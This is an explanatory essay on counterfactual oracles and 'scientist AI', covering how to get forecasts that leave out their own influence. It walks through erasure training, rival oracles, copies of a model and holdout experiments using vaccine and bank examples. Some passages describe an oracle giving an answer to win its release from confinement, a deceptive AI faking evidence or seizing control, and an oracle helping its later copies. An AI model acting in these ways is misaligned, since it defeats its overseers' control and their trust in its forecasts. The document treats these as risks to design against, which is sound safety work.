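Even if a developer could trace every model derived from its scientist AI and remove them all from the imagined world, the people who consulted the system would still want forecasts, and some would get them from another company's system. That system's answers can have much the same influence, even if it shares no weights or training text with the first.

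### When people ask somewhere else

In the vaccine example, removing all the system's outputs raised the shortage risk from 0.288 to 0.64, or to 0.56 if the reader sometimes acted on another forecaster's advice. But if a rival system issues the same warning, and both the reader and the ordering pipeline switch to it and respond as before, the risk stays at 0.288.

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw this problem in their own design, in which an oracle learns only from answers that its trainers erase before anyone reads them. Let F be the quantity in question, E₁ the event that the trainers erase the first oracle's answer, and E₂ the event that they erase the second's. If users who get no answer from the first oracle ask the second the same question, the first learns to report E(F | E₁), the expected value of F when only its own answer is missing. The users wanted E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value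 when both answers are missing. In the vaccine example, the first value would be about 0.288 and the second about 0.64. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid users from asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. A laboratory can impose that rule on its own staff, but not on everyone with an interest in the vaccine supply.

In Holtman's version of the oracle, the people who see a blank screen exist only in an imagined world, so no rule for real users can stop them from consulting another source. Holtman observes that if these imagined people routinely consult a second oracle, real users will find the first one's answers harder to interpret. If many people act on the system's forecasts but would act on a rival's just as readily, a health service could get 0.288 both with and without the system's influence. It might then wrongly conclude that nobody acts on the forecasts. The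 figure is still the right one for deciding whether to cancel the subscription.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI*, by Rubi and Johannes, argues that supposing the system doesn't exist makes matters worse. People in such a world have a reason to build an oracle, and someone asking an important question is evidence that they want one. The system may therefore predict that they will build a replacement. The replacement also assumes that it doesn't exist, so it predicts another replacement, and so on. If the chain settles, it will be on a self-consistent forecast, and there may again be several of those.

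Rubi and Johannes suggest filling the gap with a simple oracle that gives a fixed set of probabilities, so that people in the imagined world have something to consult. This keeps that world close to ours. But a hospital that noticed its forecaster giving the same probability every week would probably look for a better one. Somebody other than the system must choose the fixed probabilities, or the system could influence the answer through that choice.

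A reader of the post proposed assuming instead that, by a law of nature, nobody can ever read an oracle's predictions. A second oracle would then be as useless as the first, so nobody would bother to build it. Another reader objected that people who got no answer would build an oracle that worked, but then noticed that assuming one oracle goes unread is different from assuming they all do. The proposed law does prevent substitution, but it is hard to say what else it would change, since it would have to stop an engineer from reading a number in a server log. A more modest version would assume only that no AI system's answer to this question reaches anybody. Other software would still plan delivery routes and read scans, but people could consult only human experts about the shortage.

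### Two systems that predict each other

A rival system can matter even if nobody switches to it. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own answer, but takes into account that people will read the other's.

The bank with three self-consistent forecasts shows what can go wrong. Suppose two newspapers each have an AI, and that if one forecast disappears, depositors go by the other. Let a and b be the two forecasts. The first AI ignores its own forecast but allows for its rival's, and the second does the same, so

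a = f(b) and b = f(a).

With the curve f from that example, the only solutions are for both newspapers to announce the same figure, which can be 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A single AI that did not try to ignore its influence had the same three options. Each system has removed its own influence, but the feedback loop now runs through the other system.

The systems might reach one of these answers by repeated guessing. They start from the chance of a run if nobody published a forecast, work out what the chance would be if depositors saw that number, then repeat the step with each new number. If the starting chance is 65 per cent, the first round gives 66, the tenth gives about 83, and later rounds approach 90. If the starting chance is 55 per cent, the guesses fall towards 10. A ten-point difference in the starting chance can therefore determine whether a run is likely. Rubi and Johannes argue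 that with n oracles, each responding to the n − 1 others, the process goes through n rounds. Removing one oracle from a large group therefore makes little difference.

The loop forms only if each forecast depends on the other. If the rival published 70 per cent yesterday and will not revise it, that forecast is an ordinary fact about the world, and the only correct answer is f(0.7), or about 72 per cent. But if the rival reads that answer and publishes a revised forecast next week, the two systems can go through the same rounds in public.

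Training by erasure has the same weakness when several developers use it independently. Suppose two developers ask the same questions and each erases one answer in a hundred at random. In 99 per cent of the cases the first system learns from, the second system's answer is public, and vice versa. Each system therefore learns to predict a world that the other is influencing. The developers could avoid this by using the same random draws, so that they always erased their answers to a question together. But they would have to agree on the questions and the timing, and any competitor who didn't join would still have an influence.

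### What happens to an exact copy?

Suppose two health services run the same Predictor on separate servers and ask it the same question. It has no memory, so it gives both the same answer. The first service then asks for an estimate on the assumption that its answer has no influence. There are two views of what this assumption removes.

On the first view, the intervention removes a physical event, the message leaving the first server. The second server still sends its message and its readers still act on it, so the copy is treated as another forecaster. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle causal if it reasons this way, identifying itself with exactly one system and treating as fixed everything that its own output does not cause. This view suits a manager deciding whether to publish, because withholding the answer at one health service does not withhold it at the other.

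However, this view does not give the question a single correct answer. The first server's estimate must take into account the copy's published forecast, which is the same number, p. The condition is therefore p = f(p), which gives the three forecasts again without any rounds of guessing. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model that expects another model to give nearly the same output as itself is in essentially the same position as one whose own prediction people will read.

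The second view is that the intervention changes what the shared computation returns. Two servers running one program on one input must return the same result, so if the program returns nothing, neither health service gets a forecast and the loop disappears. But a fixed program with a fixed input has only one possible result, so supposing that it returned something else is like supposing that 7 × 8 is not 56. Philosophers call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, and they have no agreed method for working out what else would be different if it were true.

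For true copies, an engineer can get the effect of the second view without changing any arithmetic. If both servers get their Scaffold code from the same place, she can change that code so that neither releases an answer to this question. This is an ordinary intervention on a common cause, and the Predictor still computes its estimate on both servers. Setting the deployed output to "noprediction" in Bengio and colleagues' notation does much the same, because the servers share that variable. Neither method works for two systems that developers trained separately on similar data, because they have no common code or variable to change, even if their answers nearly always agree.

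Which view to use depends on the purpose. To predict what happens if one health service withholds its forecast, we should leave the copy running. To get an estimate that does not depend on itself, we have to remove the influence of both systems.

### A world without powerful AI

Hubinger and colleagues propose a much wider removal. They treat large language models as predictors of the world, and ask how people could get useful predictions from one without the predictions becoming self-fulfilling. They first consider asking for a prediction that assumes people ignore the model's output. But people seldom ignore a powerful predictor, so the prediction will depend on what would explain their ignoring it, and one possible explanation is that a deceptive AI has already taken control.

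They then suppose that people promise in advance to ignore the output whenever a random number generator gives a certain result. This makes the premise less strange, although the model may infer that somebody has tampered with the generator. A more serious problem is that other predictors may be predicting this model, on the assumption that people will read its output. The output the model would have given then still affects events through them. Hubinger and his colleagues conclude that the premise probably has to exclude all powerful AI systems, including well-behaved ones.

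They also assume that a questioner can give the model only observations, such as news reports, and cannot simply tell it that there are no powerful AIs. She might therefore give it reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make computer chips. But a powerful AI could fake those reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model puts the probability that such an AI already exists, and would fake them, at 1 in 1,000, and the probability of a real disaster at 1 in 10,000. After seeing the reports, it should put the probability of the deceptive AI at about

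0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) = 0.91.

The reports were meant to rule out powerful AI, but they have made it very likely. By this argument, a premise is safe only if it is considerably more likely than the existence of a deceptive AI that could fake it.

A scientist AI avoids some of these difficulties. It accepts statements about the world as premises, and the 2026 design treats its own silence as set from outside and needing no explanation. But silencing it doesn't stop other systems from anticipating what it would have said. That part of the argument remains strong for share prices, which many competing systems try to predict and influence, but has almost no force for rainfall.

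Rubi and Johannes likewise conclude that avoiding loops between oracles requires a world where oracles do not and cannot exist. This seems too strong, because silencing every system on this one question would also break the loop, provided rephrased versions count as the same question. Even removing all AI may not be enough, because no sharp line separates oracles from other forecasters. Rubi and Johannes mention asset bubbles, which people can create without any technical help. Two well-known economists who read each other's columns could create the same kind of loop as the newspapers' AIs.

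### How much harder does the forecast become?

In 2026, a health service that wants a forecast without the system's influence could use any of these premises:

| Premise | Where people could still turn | Similar past cases | Conflict with the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| This answer was lost | The system's other answers, its copies, rival systems | Many | None |
| This system was offline for the past year | Rival systems, models derived from it earlier | Few | Records of its answers |
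| No advanced AI exists | Human experts, simpler software | None in recent years | Records of AI use, and text that AI wrote |

The first premise changes what a few people read this week. The second may also change stock levels, contracts and habits. Under the third, manufacturers plan production differently, clinics need different staff, and the price of electricity may differ. A shortage forecast for that world is little help to someone ordering doses in this one. Some questions would no longer apply. Rubi and Johannes note that a world without AI could still produce useful research on making AI safe, but would not produce good policies for delaying its deployment.

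A wide boundary also leaves less evidence to estimate from. Holtman points out that if an oracle always answers, its records contain no case in which people saw a blank screen. He suggests using occasions when people asked a different question and the answer gave them no information about this one. This could work for a single lost answer. If 30 of 100 comparable weeks had a shortage, the estimate is 30 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. For a year-long outage, if only four comparable periods exist and the true rate is again 30 per cent, the standard error is about 23 points.

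There are no comparable cases for a 2026 world without advanced AI. Records from 2015 predate today's systems, but factories, prices and diseases were also different then. Erasure can't supply comparable cases either. As Rubi and Johannes observe, trainers can withhold answers to randomly chosen questions, but they can't let events unfold for those questions in a world where oracles are impossible.

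### When the premise contradicts the records

If a questioner adds the premise x to her question as an ordinary assumption, the Predictor has to estimate

P(y | x) = P(x and y) / P(x).

If the premise is impossible, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. The 2025 proposal also treats this as a safety problem, because when no answer is correct, training can't penalise any answer, and a hidden agent could choose whichever one suited it. The proposal would therefore have the Guardrail reject impossible premises, and also very improbable ones, especially where harm could follow.

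"This answer was lost" passes that test, because the records cannot yet show what happened to an answer the system has not given. "This system was offline for the past year" may fail if the records contain its answers. "No advanced AI exists" is far more likely to fail, because recent web records contain many pages that AI wrote and many others that discuss AI systems or report their use.

The contradiction is not always strict, because the 2026 design records most text as a claim that somebody made. A newspaper may have reported an answer that the system never gave. Suppose ten newspapers reported the system's forecast last March, and each had an independent 1 per cent chance of inventing such a story. The chance that all ten invented it separately is 10⁻²⁰. If the chance of a coordinated hoax is 10⁻⁹, then, given that the system was offline, a hoax is a hundred billion times more probable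 than ten separate inventions. The probability of a vaccine shortage is then well defined, but it applies to a country whose newspapers conspire to invent forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues have a similar worry about a model trained on data up to 2022 and asked about a world where a nuclear war happened in 2020. The model might infer that the scenario was fictional, or that a deceptive AI had manipulated the past.

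Hubinger and his colleagues consider training a model only on older data, so that nothing it has learned conflicts with the premise. A Predictor with no records after 2015 would have no records that contradict a 2026 without advanced AI. It would also have no information about this month's factory breakdown, which would seriously weaken a shortage forecast. They add that even such a model might use its own existence as evidence, since it could infer from its size and design that powerful AI had arrived.

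### Does an intervention avoid the undefined case?

In the simpler bank example, the newspaper printed an alarm whenever the bank was weak, so a weak bank without an alarm never occurred. Conditioning on that combination gives zero divided by zero. The intervention still gave a 50 per cent chance of a run, because the table contained an entry for a weak bank with no alarm. An intervention needs a rule for what would happen, and that rule can cover a case with probability zero. Bengio and colleagues accordingly say that treating released answers as interventions gives a unique and well-defined posterior.

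The 50 per cent could not have come from the records, because nobody had ever seen a weak bank without an alarm. A second causal model, in which depositors desert weak banks with or without an alarm, could fit every recorded day equally well and put the figure at 90 per cent. If the prior gives the two models equal weight, the Predictor should answer 70 per cent, and more ordinary days will not change this. The intervention has given the question a definite answer, but the answer comes from the prior. With lost answers, an occasional failure at the print works would eventually show which model was right, but no similar event can occur for a world without AI.

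The probability is also undefined if we set "no advanced AI exists" to true but still require the imagined world to contain every web page that advanced AI wrote, because no such world is possible. A twin network avoids this by keeping the records in the half that represents the actual world. The 2026 design does not need this precaution for today's answer, which cannot have affected the Predictor's training records. But a predecessor's answers over the past year may have affected those records, so imagining the system offline for that year does require both halves.

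The widest premise also has no single variable to set. "No advanced AI exists" summarises facts about many separate systems. If we set the summary to true and leave each system's own variable alone, the systems may keep operating as before. Bengio and colleagues mention a simple case of this problem, an object's mass in kilograms and in pounds. One causal model derives the pounds from the kilograms and another does the reverse. No observation can distinguish the two models, but setting the kilograms changes the pounds only in the first.

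To remove AI properly, a modeller would have to list the systems and set a variable for each. She would also have to decide when each removal began, and whether a clerk, an older program or nothing did the work instead. Two careful modellers could make these decisions differently and report different probabilities of a shortage, even if both started from the premise that no advanced AI exists.

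## Can withholding answers show whether a counterfactual answer is right?

No experiment can settle what would happen in a world without AI, but trainers can withhold a single answer and observe what happens without it. If they do this often and at random, they can compare a system's counterfactual answers with real outcomes. This procedure is called erasure, and Armstrong and O'Rourke built their oracle around it.

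### How erasure works

As a worst case, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that their oracle pursues reward, may be far more intelligent than its users, and could give at least one answer that would get it released from confinement. If its reward depends on what happens after people read its answers, it might give that answer. Trainers could remove the motive by destroying every answer unread, but then nobody would learn anything from the oracle.

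Their design works as follows. Somebody asks for a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer o. A random draw then selects a small share of answers for erasure. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. If the draw selects the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores it, waits until the true value of F is known, and scores the oracle on how close it came. The reward is

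R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One example is −(F − o)². Since only erased answers earn anything, the oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. That value doesn't depend on o, so the oracle gains nothing by trying to influence F.

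The answers to withhold have to be chosen at random, because those a Guardrail withholds come disproportionately from dangerous situations. If the choice is random and the oracle can't foresee it, the answers people read come from the same process as the answers the trainers score, so a good record on the scored answers is evidence about the ones people read.

Erasure also limits what people can ask. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the question "Will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if somebody tries the treatment after an erasure. The outcome must also arrive soon enough to be used for training. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a plan for the climate in 100 years, where the result would come too late.

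### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. After an erasure, the first company earns 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If the forecast is public, investors and customers react to it, and the company earns 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and the network predicts 6, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

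The network learned only from erased answers. Its squared error fell to zero on those answers but not on published ones. Under the rule for profits, if a company would have earned b, publishing a perfect counterfactual forecast of b makes its profit 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b. The error on published answers should therefore settle at the average of (0.3b)² over the 26 companies, which is about 19.

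An auditor who looked only at published forecasts would think this oracle was poor. For the company that would have earned 6 without a published forecast, the auditor would prefer a forecast of 10.5, because publishing it would lead to earnings of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. But an oracle that gave 10.5 would be wrong by 4.5 whenever the trainers erased its answer. Erased cases can be used to test forecasts that leave out their own influence, and published cases to test forecasts that include it.

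The companies in this experiment don't affect each other, and their profits don't depend on chance. The result confirms that the training works when nothing interferes with it, but one would want to know more before using it on a vaccine supply.

### Erasure without a reward

A scientist AI isn't supposed to pursue a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that erasure can be used without one. His oracle receives a series of observations and predicts the next one. Whenever the trainers erase a prediction, they add a special message, e, to the record. The oracle predicts what would come next if e had just appeared, whether or not it did.

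For this to work, an erased prediction must have no effect on what follows. If h is the history so far, pₙ the prediction and oₙ the next observation, then

P(oₙ | h, e, pₙ) = P(oₙ | h, e, pₙ′)

for any two predictions pₙ and pₙ′. The condition fails if an engineer reads erased forecasts in a server log. It also fails if the system answers the same question in other words and that answer goes out. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design allows trainers to erase the answers to several questions together, which would deal with the rewordings they have thought of.

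Armstrong also suggests comparing the oracle's predictions with and without e to see how much influence a prediction might have. For the company that would have earned 6, the two predictions are 6 and 10.5, a difference of 4.5. But both numbers come from the oracle, so an oracle with a poor model of investors would misjudge its influence. Comparing actual profits after erased and published forecasts avoids that problem.

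Critics doubt the design is as safe as it looks. Nobody watches the erased cases, so the automatic scorer has to be secure against a system that may be much cleverer than the scorer's engineers. Shutting the oracle down after each answer doesn't guarantee that it optimizes only for the current question. If it also optimized for the scores of later copies of itself, it could use a published answer to help them. Even an oracle with no harmful goal might publish a harmful answer by accident, especially early in training, when there have been few erasures and its answers are still poor.

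These objections are strongest against an oracle that learns from the scores. Erasure could be used only to test a scientist AI trained on a fixed dataset, without rewarding it for passing. Erasure was never meant to replace the Guardrail, which is worth keeping because the AI could still publish a harmful answer.

### Who gets the blank screen?

In the vaccine example, experimenters could toss one coin to decide whether to hide the reader's copy of the warning and another for the ordering pipeline's. With enough similar questions, they would see these rates:

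| Copies hidden | What still operates | Share of cases with a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reader, pipeline, fine-tuned model | 0.288 |
| Reader's | Pipeline, fine-tuned model | 0.384 |
| Pipeline's | Reader, fine-tuned model | 0.48 |
| Both | Fine-tuned model | 0.64 |

Suppose the system answers 0.64, the risk of a shortage without any of its outputs. If the experimenters hide only the reader's copy, they will find about 38 shortages in 100 cases and may conclude that a correct answer was wrong. None of the four rows tests 0.80, the risk without the outputs or the fine-tuned model, because that model keeps advising the wholesaler even when today's warning is withheld.

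The experiment also includes what people and software do when the screen is blank, so the last row would show 0.56 if the reader sometimes turned to another forecaster. If experimenters want to use a default answer instead of silence, they have to send that answer.

Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose withholding a risk score from a random group of patients, the holdout set. These patients get ordinary care, so their outcomes show the risk when no score guides treatment. Developers then train the next version of the score on these patients' data. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who had a score but received no treatment can't serve as a substitute, for much the same reason that answers blocked by the Guardrail can't.

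They also consider giving patients in the holdout set a default score based only on expert opinion, without telling doctors which patients these are. This would keep doctors from treating a patient differently just because a score was missing, but the result would describe care guided by expert opinion rather than care with no score.

### When the published answers reach the withheld cases

A doctor who has used a score for a year may have learned which patients it ranks as high-risk, and may treat a similar patient in the holdout set accordingly. The score then influences a patient for whom nobody calculated it. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that what happens to one person depends on the treatment others received. As Hudgens and Halloran (2008) explain in *Toward Causal Inference With Interference*, most causal analysis assumes no interference, but infectious diseases break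 this assumption because an unvaccinated person is safer if the neighbours are vaccinated. *Network experiment designs for inferring causal effects under interference* describes the same problem in online experiments, where a treatment can spill over from the users who receive it to those who don't.

The usual remedy is to withhold answers from whole groups. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes trials that randomise twice, first choosing how to treat each group and then choosing whom to treat within it. The analysis assumes partial interference, meaning people can affect others in their own group but not in other groups. A trial in Honduras, reported in *Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change*, randomised villages and then households, because new habits might spread from one household to the next.

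Suppose a scientist AI sends shortage forecasts to 90 per cent of the hospitals in some regions and to none in others. The hospitals in each region share a warehouse, so those that see a warning and order early leave less for the rest.

| Hospital | Risk of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Silent region | 0.64 |
| Forecast region, receives the forecast | 0.30 |
| Forecast region, forecast withheld | 0.75 |

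An experimenter who had only the forecast regions would compare 0.30 with 0.75 and conclude that the forecasts lowered risk by 0.45, which is the direct effect. But 0.11 of that gap is an indirect effect, because the forecasts raised the risk at hospitals that didn't get them. A hospital that receives the forecast has a risk 0.34 lower than one in a silent region, which is the total effect. The average risk across all hospitals in a forecast region is 0.345, so the overall fall is 0.295.

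If the system had answered 0.64 to a question about a world without any of its forecasts, erasing single answers in the forecast regions would give 0.75 and make the system look wrong by 0.11. The 0.75 is the right number for a hospital considering whether to ignore the forecasts while its neighbours keep reading them.

Interference also matters if a company uses the results to choose between versions of a Predictor. Bengio and colleagues forbid selecting a Predictor by the consequences of its answers, and choosing by scores on unread answers seems to comply with that ban. But if a version's published forecasts made orders more regular everywhere, the withheld cases could also become easier to predict, and that version would then be chosen partly because of its influence. It is therefore safer to use erasure to check a finished Predictor than to choose between versions.

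Group-level withholding fails when everybody depends on the same supply. If one factory makes all the vaccine, orders in one region affect every other region, so the whole country is a single group. The health service could withhold forecasts nationwide in randomly chosen months, but doses ordered in a month with forecasts would still be in the warehouse during a following month without them.

### What each outcome costs

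Suppose the system answers 1,000 questions like the one about the vaccine, and its trainers erase 1 per cent of the answers. That leaves 10 outcomes. If the true rate of shortages without the outputs is 0.64, the standard error of the estimate is

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 10) = 0.15.

A 95 per cent interval of about 0.34 to 0.94 would include 0.384, 0.56 and 0.80, so the test could hardly distinguish one boundary from another. The trainers would need 144 erasures to reduce the standard error to 0.04, which would take 14,400 questions at the same rate.

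Erasing more answers is quicker but harms people. Each erasure in the example raises the chance of a shortage from 0.288 to 0.64, so 144 erasures would cause about 51 extra shortages. Withholding answers from groups requires even more data because hospitals in the same region tend to run short together. If answers are withheld from ten regions of 100 hospitals each, and outcomes within a region have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 outcomes provide about as much information as 92 independent ones.

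Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues treat the size of the holdout set as a trade-off. Let N be the number of patients, n the number in the holdout set, k₁ the average cost of a patient without a score, and k₂(n) the average cost of a patient whose score the developers trained on n others. The total cost is

ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

A larger holdout set leaves more patients without a score but makes the next score better for everyone else. If k₂(n) has the simple form c + a/n, the cost is lowest at n = √(aN/(k₁ − c)). Quadrupling the number of patients then only doubles the best size for the holdout set, so the share of patients who go without a score falls as the population grows.

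They applied the method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best holdout set had about 10,271 women, or 2.6 per cent. Without access to the original patient data, they used synthetic data to estimate how the score improves with more training, so the figure is an illustration rather than a recommendation.

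Withholding a useful score from 10,000 pregnant women needs a defence. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that without a holdout set the score will become inaccurate for everybody, which may hurt more people than withholding it would. They accept that the argument fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. A health service might reasonably decide that this exception covers an emergency warning but not a routine monthly forecast.

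### Measuring the influence of a search engine

Researchers outside a company can run this kind of experiment without its cooperation. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much search engines steer users through the order of their results. Their Chrome extension hid each page of results for about 40 milliseconds, chose an arrangement at random, and then displayed the page that way. Some arrangements left the page unchanged, while others swapped two results or removed the advertisements and shopping boxes.

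Eighty-five people used the extension between September 2023 and January 2024 and made 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly all were on Google. The top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent when the extension swapped it with the second result. When the extension moved it to third place, its share was 27 percentage points lower than in its usual place. On the small share of searches where Google shows a shopping box, the combination of advertisements, boxes and a swap reduced the top result's clicks by 66 per cent.

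Mendler-Dünner and colleagues used these numbers to put a lower bound on performative power, a measure of how much a system can change outcomes by acting differently. If z_a(q) is the outcome of case q when the system takes action a, and a₀ is what it does now, then

PP = max over a of the average over q of E|z_a₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

A difference between two average rates can't exceed this quantity but may be much smaller. Suppose that in every 100 cases, a forecast prevents 40 shortages by prompting early orders and causes 40 others by prompting hoarding. The rate of shortages is the same with and without the forecast, so an erasure experiment would find no influence on average, even though the forecast changed the outcome in 80 cases.

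The researchers had contacted the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. They also assumed that altering a page doesn't change how a user responds to later searches, so they kept the changes small. The European Commission had abandoned an earlier experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

For a scientist AI, the nearest equivalent would be an extension that hides or replaces forecasts on volunteers' screens. It would need no access to the Predictor, but it could test only the narrowest boundary, which includes just the reader's copy of a forecast. The search experiment also replaced one ranking with another rather than removing it, so it measured the effect of choosing the order of results, not the effect of having a search engine.

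### What no experiment can reach

Experimenters can test some boundaries only before derived models spread. While one company holds the only fine-tuned copy, it could agree to switch the copy off whenever the system's own outputs are withheld. If the wholesaler had nothing else to consult, the rate of shortages would then be close to 0.80. But once anyone has published the weights, or distilled the system without permission, no one can switch off every model derived from it, and withholding the forecasts from a region doesn't stop people there from using a model that learned from them elsewhere.

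Switching a copy off today also leaves its past effects in place. The wholesaler may already have dismissed its own analysts or signed contracts on the model's advice. The developer could test a world in which nobody had ever received an answer only if it had chosen regions at random before launch and kept the model's answers and every derived model out of them ever since.

Erasure also tests rates, not single cases, because the trainers either publish the answer to a question or erase it, and never see the other outcome. More erasures would therefore not narrow the auditor's range of 0.49 to 0.90 for a month that passed without a shortage. They would only confirm the rates of 0.288 and 0.64 from which that range is calculated.

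Correct answers for the boundaries that can be tested don't show that the answers for the others are correct. For example, there are two possible causal models of the vaccine supply. In the first, the risk without any response is 0.80, and the fine-tuned model's advice reduces it by a fifth. In the second, the risk without any response is 0.64, and the advice has no effect. Both give exactly the four rates in the table of hidden copies, so no experiment on the system's own outputs can distinguish them, but they give different risks without the fine-tuned model. A month in which the wholesaler's model broke down would provide some evidence, but that month wouldn't have been chosen at random, and whatever broke the model might also have delayed the vaccine.
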